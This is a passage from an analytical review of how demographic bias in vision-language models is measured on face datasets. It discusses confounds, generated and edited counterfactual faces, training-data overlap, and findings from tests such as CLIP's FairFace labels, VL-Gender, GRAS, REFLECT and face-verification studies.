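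Hiding objects also changed the models' rankings, which is more worrying for anyone choosing a model. On FACET, Qwen2-VL was the least biased generative model with the original images and the second most biased when objects were hidden. A buyer who relied on the original ranking could have chosen it because of the objects that happened to be in the pictures.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such confounds, because many features have no labels and nobody can balance what they haven't labelled. They recommend publishing every bias score together with its average change under edits like these. They would trust a model with a score of 0.05 and an average change of 10% more than one with 0.03 and 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers:

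combined score = bias × (1 + α × change)

where α sets how much stability counts. With α = 1, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the *less* stable model still comes out better. The order reverses only if α is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately is simpler and doesn't require anyone to choose α.

These results come from whole scenes, not cropped faces. A tight crop would remove most of the objects and background, which had the largest effects, but would leave differences in colour. The 175% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to FairFace or UTKFace.

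### Opposite results on skin tone

Because of confounds, a model can even appear to serve a group better on one dataset and worse on another. Faster R-CNN, the person detector tested on *FACET*, drew more accurate boxes around people with lighter skin, but Xiang and colleagues found that person detectors did better on people with darker skin on FHIBE.

To find out why, the researchers used FHIBE's detailed labels to predict how well a detector would do on each image. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kept the most predictive features, usually six. They then used a single decision tree to see whether each feature was associated with better or worse results. Body pose, hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible body landmarks were all linked to performance. FHIBE marks up to 33 landmarks per person, such as an eye or a foot,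 so a low count usually means something hides part of the body.

Faster R-CNN did better when more landmarks were visible. Among images with many visible landmarks, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. They conclude that most of the overall difference came from images where part of the body was hidden.

This explanation is plausible, but it leaves two possibilities open. People with lighter skin may have been partly hidden more often, in which case skin tone itself might not matter. Or the detector may perform worse on partly hidden bodies when the skin is lighter, which would be a real disparity. Comparing skin tones among images with few visible landmarks would help tell these apart. The subset is also smaller than the full set, so a gap could remain there without being statistically significant.

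The analysis explains FHIBE's result better than FACET's. One possible cause of the gap in FACET is the skin tone label. Annotators judged skin tone from the photograph, and a person in shadow looks darker and may also be harder to outline. Bad lighting could therefore both put people in the darker groups and lower the detector's score. FHIBE's participants reported their own skin tone, which avoids this problem. FACET has labels for lighting and for how much of each person is visible, so a tester could check whether its gap persists among well-lit, fully visible people.

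Matching people on a label works only if the label means the same thing in each group. In FHIBE, "no visible hair" often meant baldness for men, but for women it usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

### Generating faces that differ in one way

Instead of labelling every possible confound, a tester can make counterfactual faces, which are meant to differ only in the attribute being tested. One way is to generate the people from scratch. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested one version of CLIP on a set of generated faces that they call CausalFace. Other researchers had made it to test face recognition, in these steps:

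1. An image generator produced 100 random faces.
2. The researchers turned each into six versions: Asian, Black and white, each as a man and as a woman. Face shape, clothing and background stayed as similar as possible.
3. They varied each version's age, smile, lighting and head angle, one at a time. This gave 30 images per version, or 18,000 in total.
4. Nine people rated each attribute of each image, to check that the intended change had worked and that the person still looked the same.

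Hausladen and colleagues used CLIP to compare the faces with words that psychologists use to study first impressions, such as "friendly", "competent" and "powerful". They scored each face by how much more closely it matched "a photo of a friendly person" than "a photo of a person". Subtracting the neutral text's score matters because CLIP matched even that text better to Asian women, and worse to Black men, than to the other groups.

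They then drew pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and measured how far apart the scores were. Changing the lighting had about the same effect as changing the age, and changing the smile had a larger effect than changing the age. The largest differences were between different people of the same race, gender and age.

The comparison between smiling and age depends on how large a change counts as one step, since a faint smile and a broad grin are further apart than the ages of 40 and 45. Hausladen and colleagues set a minimum step for both, but there is no standard way to match a change in smile to a number of years. Whatever the exact ranking, expression and lighting clearly affect CLIP's judgements, and neither FairFace nor UTKFace labels expression.

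Smiling also affected scores more for some groups than for others. Black women had the lowest competence scores of the six groups among the least smiling faces and the highest among the most smiling. Testing the same model on only neutral portraits or only cheerful ones could therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

Some patterns for Black women, including how their scores changed with age, appeared in CausalFace but not in FairFace or UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences between the real photographs hid these patterns. Random differences should mostly average out over the 38,744 FairFace images they used, except in small groups such as older Black women. So the real photographs may differ between groups in a way that cancels the patterns, or the generator used for CausalFace may have created them, for example by ageing Black women's faces in an unusual way.

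The researchers checked that CLIP scores the generated faces much as it scores real ones overall. For example, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than a text that mentioned race for 51% of the generated white faces in CausalFace, compared with 54% of the real ones in FairFace and 33% in UTKFace. This is reassuring about the set as a whole, but an average over all white faces can't show whether the generator distorted one small group.

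### Editing real photographs

Chen and colleagues made FOCUS, a set of 480 edited photographs, from real pictures. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They then used Gemini 3 Pro Image, a Google image editor, to produce ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders. The instructions, which differed only in the name of the group, were to keep the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age, and to change little besides the face. The set leaves out the originals, so a test never compares an edited face with an unedited one.

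On average, pixels inside the face changed about six times as much as those outside it. GPT-4o labelled a sample of the resulting images, and its labels matched the intended race for 97.9% of them and the intended gender for all of them. But in 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. This could matter because smiles strongly affected CLIP, so Chen and colleagues repeated one test without those images. The pattern between groups was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

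REFLECT, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, uses FOCUS. It tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, all now behind the leading models. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer to every multiple-choice question, so its results provide little information.

In the first task, a model saw two versions of one photograph and chose between them in answer to a question about income, education or whom it would rather approach. Chen and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19% of all pairs, mostly because the model refused to answer. For the question about whom to approach, they discarded 35%.

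Ten groups form 45 pairings, such as Black women against white men. The table shows the share of these pairings in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The models usually chose men as the higher earners and women as more approachable. On income, they often chose white men, and they chose almost every other group over Black women. The background and clothes were the same, so they can't explain these differences.

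These results are harder to interpret because the models were instructed to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that reproduces a stereotype only under such instructions could give the same answers as one that also applies it in other tasks.

The other two tasks had no such instruction. When the models chose a salary bracket for a single portrait, they gave men higher brackets than women and usually gave white people higher ones than other groups. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men.

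The third task, recommending a salary, is closest to a real decision. Each portrait appeared with 50 different biographies for the occupation. The evidence of bias is much weaker here. With all six occupations combined, the effect of race was statistically significant for Llama (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47), and the effect of gender was not significant for any of the three. Combining occupations can hide opposing effects, and Gemini's recommendations for cooks differed clearly by race (p < 0.001). GPT-5's only significant race effect was for doctors (p = 0.039), which could easily be chance given that six occupations were tested.

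Even these tests may find significant differences too easily, because they treat the 50 recommendations for each face as independent. One oddly edited face would affect all 50 of its recommendations, and with only eight source photographs per occupation, a few such faces could affect the results.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs with varied scenes. They measured how far Gemini's answers for each group were from its answers for everyone. For salary, this distance was 2.5 times as large on VisBias as on FOCUS for men, and 12 times as large for Middle Eastern people. But for education, it was smaller on VisBias for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. These results fit the idea that confounds can hide differences as well as exaggerate them, although the two sets also contain different people.

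Chen and colleagues asked the model for a short explanation with each answer. In 57% of the explanations for salary and 65% of those for education, the model mentioned the context rather than the person's demographic features. But the context was the same in all ten versions of a photograph, so it can't explain why the answers differed between groups.

### What the image generator decides

Counterfactual faces remove many confounds, but the results depend heavily on the image generator. An instruction such as "Latino female" fits many faces, and the generator may produce whatever was typical in its training pictures. If its Black women look older, sterner or less wealthy than its white women, the test will also measure the VLM's reaction to those differences. Chen and colleagues told the image editor to avoid caricatures, but this helps only with the obvious cases.

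One way to check this is to use a second generator. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of the photographs with an OpenAI image editor and gave three VLMs the multiple-choice questions again. For each VLM and question, they counted how often the two editors' images produced gaps in the same direction. Agreement ranged from 50% to 100%, and it was 50%, the level expected by chance, for five of the 12 VLM-question pairs. Chen and colleagues regard the check as initial evidence that their results don't depend on one editor. It seems more like a sign that the direction of a small gap can depend on the editor, although 12 photographs are too few to be sure.

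An editor also cannot change only "race" in a photograph. An editor who changes skin colour, eyes, nose and lips must also decide whether to change the hair. If the hair changes too, the VLM may be reacting to the hairstyle. If it stays the same, the result may be a Black woman with hair that few Black women have, and the VLM may react to the odd combination. Brightness raises a similar problem. Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the groups in CausalFace, but darker skin itself makes a picture darker. Brightening the whole image to compensate would change the skin or the background.

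Gender comparisons have the same difficulty. FOCUS keeps the original body and clothes, so some versions have a woman's face on a man's body. The gender gap in salary brackets was about a third larger in these mismatched images than in matched ones. The gap remained in matched images, so the mismatch isn't the main cause. But matched images also needed less editing, which makes the effects of mismatch and editing hard to separate.

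Counterfactual faces are better than real photographs for testing whether a model reacts to a particular change in a face. They are a poor guide to how often a model will treat real users differently, because FOCUS starts from only 48 photographs and CausalFace from 100 generated people. Real photographs cover far more kinds of people but leave the cause of a gap uncertain. If both kinds of test show the same gap, the evidence for it is much stronger than either result alone.

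### Photographs the model has already seen

Xiang and colleagues warn that many test sets for VLMs reuse images from the web, which may also be in the models' training data. A model trained on a photograph and its caption can do better on that photograph than on a new one. This affects comparisons between groups if the training data includes more of one group's test images than another's.

Suppose a model gets 98% of the photographs it saw in training right and 90% of new ones, whatever the person's race. If its training data included 40% of the white faces in a test set and 10% of the Black faces, it will score 93.2% on the white faces and 90.8% on the Black faces. The 2.4-point gap comes entirely from this difference in overlap with the training data, and it would appear even if the test set had equal numbers of white and Black faces.

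Celebrity photographs are the riskiest, because the model may recognise the person. If it recommends a high salary for a famous actor, the recommendation may reflect the actor's career. White people make up the majority of most celebrity sets, so this effect could look like a preference for them.

Generated and edited faces reduce the problem but don't always remove it. CLIP came out in 2021, two years before CausalFace, so it can't have trained on CausalFace's images. FOCUS uses new versions of existing photographs, and a model trained on an original may recognize the version closest to it most easily.

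FHIBE's images should be less likely to be in a model's training data because of its ban on training and because Sony removed people whose pictures it found online. But the search software could miss social media pages that require a login, and the ban depends on developers obeying it.

Outside testers can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, but they can compare results on old web photographs with results on new, unpublished photographs of similar people. If a gap between groups appears only on the old photographs, a likely cause is that the model saw some of them in training. The new photographs are useful only while they stay private, so other researchers can't check them.

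## What tests on balanced face sets have found in vision-language models

OpenAI ran the first bias test of its CLIP model. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave the model 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen labels paired each of FairFace's seven races with a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model is now old, but later researchers copied the test's design, so the design's peculiarities affect their results too.

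### Animal and crime labels in OpenAI's test

CLIP gave an animal label to 14.4% of the Black faces. The rate was under 8% for every other group, and zero for East Asian faces. CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of White faces, 24.4% of Indian faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces. It gave them to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

Agarwal and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the animal labels (12.6% to 16.4% for Black faces). If the sample had about 1,400 faces of each race, the rates of crime-related labels for White, Indian and Black faces have margins of error of about two percentage points. The difference between White and Indian faces would then be within sampling noise, but the difference between White and Black faces would not.

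The high rate for white faces is still hard to interpret. CLIP picks whichever label matches best, so it can pick "criminal" because that label matches the face well or because the harmless labels match badly. Web captions probably mention that someone is white less often than that someone is East Asian, which would make "white man" a weak match for white faces. Consistent with this, Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP matched about half of FairFace's white faces better to "a photo of a person" than to a text that mentioned race. A tester could separate the two explanations by subtracting each face's match to a neutral text, as Hausladen and colleagues did.

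None of the labels in the test suited children. CLIP gave about 14% of people under 20 an animal label and about 18% a crime label, while about 12% of people aged 20 to 60 got a crime label. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds with any harmful label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The share for people in their thirties hardly changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

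This matters for race because FairFace doesn't balance age within each race, and a group with more children would get more harmful labels for that reason alone. Age probably can't explain the largest gaps, though. If only age mattered, the Black faces would have to be mostly children and teenagers to be labeled as animals 14.4% of the time. White faces also got crime-related labels more often than any of the broad age groups OpenAI reported.

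Agarwal and colleagues give results by race only for the original 21 labels. Many of the Black faces that CLIP gave animal labels may have been children's, and the published figures don't show how much of the racial gap would remain if "child" were added to the labels. A better comparison would use people of the same age and include a harmless label that fits them.

### DataComp's repeat of the test

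In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on two contrastive models with the same architecture as the CLIP model that OpenAI had tested. They trained the first (called "filtered" here) on selected web images with blurred faces, and the second ("mixed") on those images plus four outside collections with unblurred faces. The table shows the percentage of FairFace faces that received each kind of label.

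| Race label | CLIP, animal | CLIP, crime | Filtered model, crime | Mixed model, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

Animal labels almost disappeared, with a highest rate for any race of 0.1% on FairFace and 0.2% on UTKFace. Gadre and colleagues tested the animal and crime labels separately, but this can't explain the drop, because having fewer alternative labels could only have made the animal labels more common.

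Crime labels remained common, but the groups that received them most often varied by model. White faces received them most often from CLIP and the filtered model and least often from the mixed model. The rate for East Asian faces was 1.3% in one model and 30.9% in another. Gadre and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. Since the filtered and mixed models were tested on the same faces and labels, their difference must come from training.

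Both models also classified each person's gender. The filtered model was right for 79.3% of Black men on FairFace, its lowest score for any group of men in that set, but for 95.4% of Black men on UTKFace, its highest score for men. East and Southeast Asian men had low scores on FairFace (80.7% and 83.0%), as did Asian men on UTKFace (73.1%). The evidence of a problem is therefore stronger for Asian men than for Black men, whose low score on FairFace may come from the kinds of photographs in that set. The Gender Shades pattern did not appear on either set, since the filtered model was right for more than 95% of Black women on both.

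### Larger training sets and the label "criminal"

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, studied how training on more web images affects a contrastive model. They compared 14 versions of OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned images. They tested the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, of 197 Black, 183 white, 109 Asian and 108 Latino people. The set isn't balanced by race, but it controls many confounds. Everyone has a neutral expression, wears the same grey T-shirt, sits in the same lighting and reported their own race.

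The next table gives the percentage of each group that two of the architectures labelled "criminal".

| Group | Large model, 400 million images | Large model, 2 billion | Smaller model, 400 million | Smaller model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4 | 77.4 | 89.0 | 49.5 |
| Latino men | 1.9 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 38.5 |
| White men | 8.1 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 26.9 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 28.8 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
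| Black women | 21.2 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 32.7 |
| Latina women | 3.6 | 39.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| White women | 2.2 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 21.1 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the large model's rate rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These are percentage-point increases, and the rate for Black men rose sixfold. The rate for white men also rose steeply. The gap between Black and white men grew from 4 points to 16, while the ratio of Black men's rate to white men's fell from 1.5 to 1.3.

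The percentages imply that each of these two groups had 93 men, so the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, before correcting for the number of comparisons. The sample is big enough to show that the large model's behaviour changed, but too small to rank the groups precisely.

The labels also make these rates look worse than OpenAI's. Birhane and colleagues used the same seven insulting labels but only one harmless label, "human being", which people rarely write in a caption. OpenAI's test had 14 harmless labels. A rate of 77% in one test and 16% in the other doesn't mean that the newer model would be five times as likely to label a Black man a criminal if both had the same labels to choose from. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels could reverse their results.

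The comparison also changed more than the amount of data. The makers of the larger set accepted images whose captions fitted less well, and the models may have differed in training length and batch size. In the smaller model, the "criminal" rate fell with the larger set for every group except white women. So the study is good evidence that adding web data doesn't reliably reduce bias, but weak evidence that it generally makes bias worse.

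*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports the same increase for Black women, from 21.2% to 41.3%, on the same faces. It probably describes the same pair of models, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* adds some support by citing a separate comparison, in which training OpenCLIP on the larger set instead of the smaller one doubled gender skew and increased race skew.

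Birhane and colleagues also noticed, in preliminary checks, that the "criminal" label correlated with wide faces and prominent cheekbones. If further checks confirm this, the models' labels depend partly on face shape, which varies within every race.

### CLIP and BLIP-2 on FHIBE

FHIBE is roughly balanced on pronouns but not on ancestry. When Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose among 16 texts about gender, it chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he/him" and 38% of those who use "she/her". They take this to mean that CLIP treats men as the default kind of person. CLIP also made more mistakes about people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype for their gender, such as men with long hair.

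Another test measured how well CLIP recognises scenes. Covering the person made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. Seeing a person seems to make CLIP more likely to choose "outdoors", and the effect was strongest for people with African ancestry. This evidence is fairly convincing because the test compares each photograph with a copy in which the person is covered. CLIP also chose rural settings more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, but that could partly reflect where the participants took their pictures.

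BLIP-2, an early generative VLM, misgendered people who use "she/her" about five times as often as those who use "he/him". When asked why a person was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". It sometimes answered questions about a person's job with "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief".

Xiang and colleagues also asked BLIP-2 what crime the person in each picture had committed. The question makes a bad answer likely, since nobody pictured was known to have committed a crime. But the question was the same for every picture, and toxic answers were more common for men, people with darker skin and people with African or Asian ancestry.

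### VL-Gender: 22 models and 81 questions

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, built VL-Gender, a set of 5,000 images that excludes children and is balanced by gender, and by ethnicity where labels existed. They took 1,000 images each from MIAP, PHASE and PATA, and 2,000 from FairFace, half with a narrow margin around the face and half with a wide one.

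Girrbach and colleagues had another VLM check every candidate image for signs of an occupation, such as work clothes, and dropped the images it flagged to keep these clues from confounding the results. The VLM's judgements had good agreement with GPT-4V's (a kappa of 0.72), but it may still have missed some images.

Girrbach and colleagues tested 22 open models with 1 billion to 34 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a person had one of 20 personality traits or 21 work skills, or would suit one of 40 occupations. They varied the wording of the prompts and let the models answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". They then compared the average probability of "yes" for men and women, and counted a difference as bias if it was significant at p < 0.001.

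Every model showed a significant gender difference on more than 65% of the traits, and two reached 95%. The models more often called men moody, arrogant, stubborn and irritable. They linked men to leading and working under pressure, and women to communicating well and multitasking. The occupations they linked to each gender largely matched the US job market, such as carpenter for men and nurse for women. "Unsure" was the correct answer to these questions, but the model families gave it only 9% to 31% of the time on average.

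These percentages show how many differences were significant but give little indication of how large they were. Occupational bias was strongest in some of the most capable models. This could be a real effect of training, but more capable models may also answer more consistently, which would make a difference of the same size easier to detect. The results are broken down only by gender, so they don't show whether Black women and white women got the same answers.

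VL-Gender's method also needs the model's probability for each answer, which companies generally don't provide for closed models. This helps explain why so many published tests cover small open models.

### GRAS: a bias score that is always near 100

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, introduced GRAS, which has 5,010 photographs and covers race, skin tone, gender and age. FairFace supplied 3,570 of them, a total consistent with 51 adults for each combination of seven races, two genders and five age bands. The other 1,440 come from a different collection and are divided equally among the ten Monk skin tones.

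Each model answers questions about 100 personality traits, such as "honest" and "cruel", with five wordings per trait, for a total of about 2.5 million prompts per model. The GRAS score is the number of traits, out of 100, on which the model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over the four attributes. A trait counts if at least one of its five wordings gives p ≤ 0.05.

All five models scored between 98 and 100. Even a perfectly fair model would score above the ideal of 0 that Malik and colleagues use for comparison, because each wording has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its score would be about 5 if the five wordings always gave the same result, and about 23 if their results were independent.

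The score also doesn't measure the size of the bias. With 1,785 men and 1,785 women, a difference of 7% of a standard deviation is enough to count as bias, and adding more faces would push almost any model's score towards 100. A buyer therefore can't tell from a score of 98 whether the bias is trivial or severe, or whether LLaVA-1.5 (98) is really less biased than Phi-4 (100).

The results for each group are more useful. The next table shows the percentage of the 50 negative traits for which a group got more "yes" answers than average.

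| Group | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 86 | 100 | 62 | 98 | 72 |
| East Asian | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| White | 58 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 98 |
| Black | 26 | 98 | 46 | 66 | 84 |
| Middle Eastern | 92 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Skin tone 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Skin tone 9 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Malik and colleagues' table apparently counts a trait for a group only if the group is above average in all five wordings. If so, its patterns are stronger than their description suggests. They say that one wording is enough, but that can't be right. With equal numbers of men and women, in each wording one gender must be above average unless the two tie, so the percentages for men and women would add up to at least 100. For PaliGemma 2 they add up to 86.

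Results from the five models agree for men, Middle Eastern people and people with dark skin, but not for Black or White people. All five rate faces with skin tone 9 poorly, but not all do so for Black faces. This may be because the two comparisons use different photographs, and poor lighting can make a person look both darker and less friendly. Neither source labels facial expressions, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge. Smiles strongly affected CLIP's first impressions, so unsmiling faces could explain part of the results for men and Middle Eastern people.

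### When the question reverses the gap

*Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine generative models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on UTKFace and on 5,481 single-person photographs from FACET. Neither set is balanced. For the FACET photographs, each model either picked the person's job from a list of 52 or answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the person had a particular job. Wu and colleagues measured recall, the share of people whose job the model correctly recognised.

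GPT-4o's recall differed between men and women by 2.6 points with the list, and by 10.9 points in the opposite direction with the yes-or-no question. Wu and colleagues describe the list as favouring women and the yes-or-no question as favouring men. The gap reversed in this way for eight of the nine models, and the ninth had almost no gap with the list.

The main results don't include margins of error. Even if half of the 5,481 people were women, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 2.6-point gap would be about 2.4 points, so that gap alone is weak evidence. The 10.9-point gap is clearly real, and eight reversals out of nine are unlikely to be a coincidence.

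The question format also affected GPT-4o's gaps by skin tone and by age, which were between 7 and 13 points with the list and between 1 and 4 points with the yes-or-no question. The smaller gaps don't mean that the yes-or-no question made the model fairer, because a model that answers "yes" every time has a recall of 100% for every group and therefore no gap. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model recognised about half of the jobs from the list but more than 90% with the yes-or-no question, probably because it answers "yes" too easily. A tester who uses the yes-or-no format should also ask about jobs the person doesn't have.

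### Face verification with nine open models

Face verification has a right answer, unlike the questions about personality. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores.

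The tests used two face sets, RFW and IJB-C. RFW is balanced, with 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching pairs for each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. IJB-C isn't balanced. Of the 10,000 comparisons drawn from it, about 5,000 were between two Caucasian people and only 670 were between two African people.

Öztürk and colleagues report the equal error rate. A tester sets a cut-off score above which two pictures count as the same person. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches between strangers but misses more true matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where both mistakes occur at the same rate, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows the equal error rate for the three models with the lowest overall error rates on RFW, leaving out near-ties.

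| Model | RFW, African | RFW, Caucasian | IJB-C, African | IJB-C, Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 35.3% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.6% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9% | 34.5% | 9.2% | 11.1% |

African faces had the highest error rate in all eight models on RFW, but Caucasian faces had the highest in five of the eight on IJB-C. The difference in balance between the two sets can't directly cause this reversal, although the small groups in IJB-C make its results noisier. For example, FaceLLM-8B's 4.7% error rate for African faces has a margin of error of at least 1.6 points, so its difference from the Caucasian rate could easily be due to chance.

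The rest is more likely due to the photographs. IJB-C has about 20 pictures or video frames in each template, the set of images that represents one person in a comparison, while RFW has about four. The models' scores are averages over all pairs of pictures, so a group with more or clearer pictures has an advantage.

FaceLLM-8B, the only model specialised in faces, was the most accurate on RFW but had the largest gap between groups in false match rates. With the same cut-off for everyone, it wrongly matched about 61% of pairs of strangers in one group and 13% in another. Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates, but its equal error rate of 49% means it was practically guessing. Similarly, Llama 3.2 Vision looked fair in FairLens because it made unsupported judgements about nearly everyone.

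Öztürk and colleagues used one wording and reported no confidence intervals. They conclude that gender gaps were smaller than ethnic ones. This is probably true for these models, but part of the difference may come from having four ethnic groups and only two genders.

### Which findings hold up across tests

The most consistent finding is that models attach hostile labels to men more often than to women. It appears in OpenAI's test, most of the OpenCLIP results, BLIP-2's answers about crime, VL-Gender and GRAS. These tests overlap, since three of them use FairFace. Men may also smile less in everyday photographs, which could explain some of the difference. But everyone in the Chicago Face Database portraits has a neutral expression, and most of the OpenCLIP models' results there show the same pattern, so smiling probably isn't the whole explanation.

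The models show recurring stereotypes, some favourable to women and some to men, rather than a general preference for women. The models in VL-Gender linked men to leadership, and those in REFLECT usually chose men as the higher earners.

Findings about race are much less consistent. Black people fared worst on CLIP's animal labels, in most of the OpenCLIP results and in face verification on RFW, but DataComp's filtered model gave them the fewest crime labels. Middle Eastern people had the worst results in GRAS but about average ones in DataComp's mixed model. A ranking of races from one model and test set can't safely be applied to another model or set, nor can a finding that some group has no problem.

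Wording affects some results more than others. Changing "Indian person" to "Indian citizen" made little difference in IndicFairFace. But adding "child" halved the harmful labels for teenagers in OpenAI's test, and switching from a list to a yes-or-no question reversed the gender gap in eight models. The threshold for reporting a label can also matter. When Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, the labels that passed a 4% probability threshold included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both genders. At a 0.5% threshold, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

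The leading models of late 2026 are newer or larger than every model in these tests. The closest are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, tested in FairLens and REFLECT, but both have successors. The drop in animal labels between CLIP and DataComp's models shows how completely a result can change between models, while the crime labels show that a problem can persist but affect different people. A tester with a new model has good reason to recheck the old findings first, using several wordings and at least two sets of faces.
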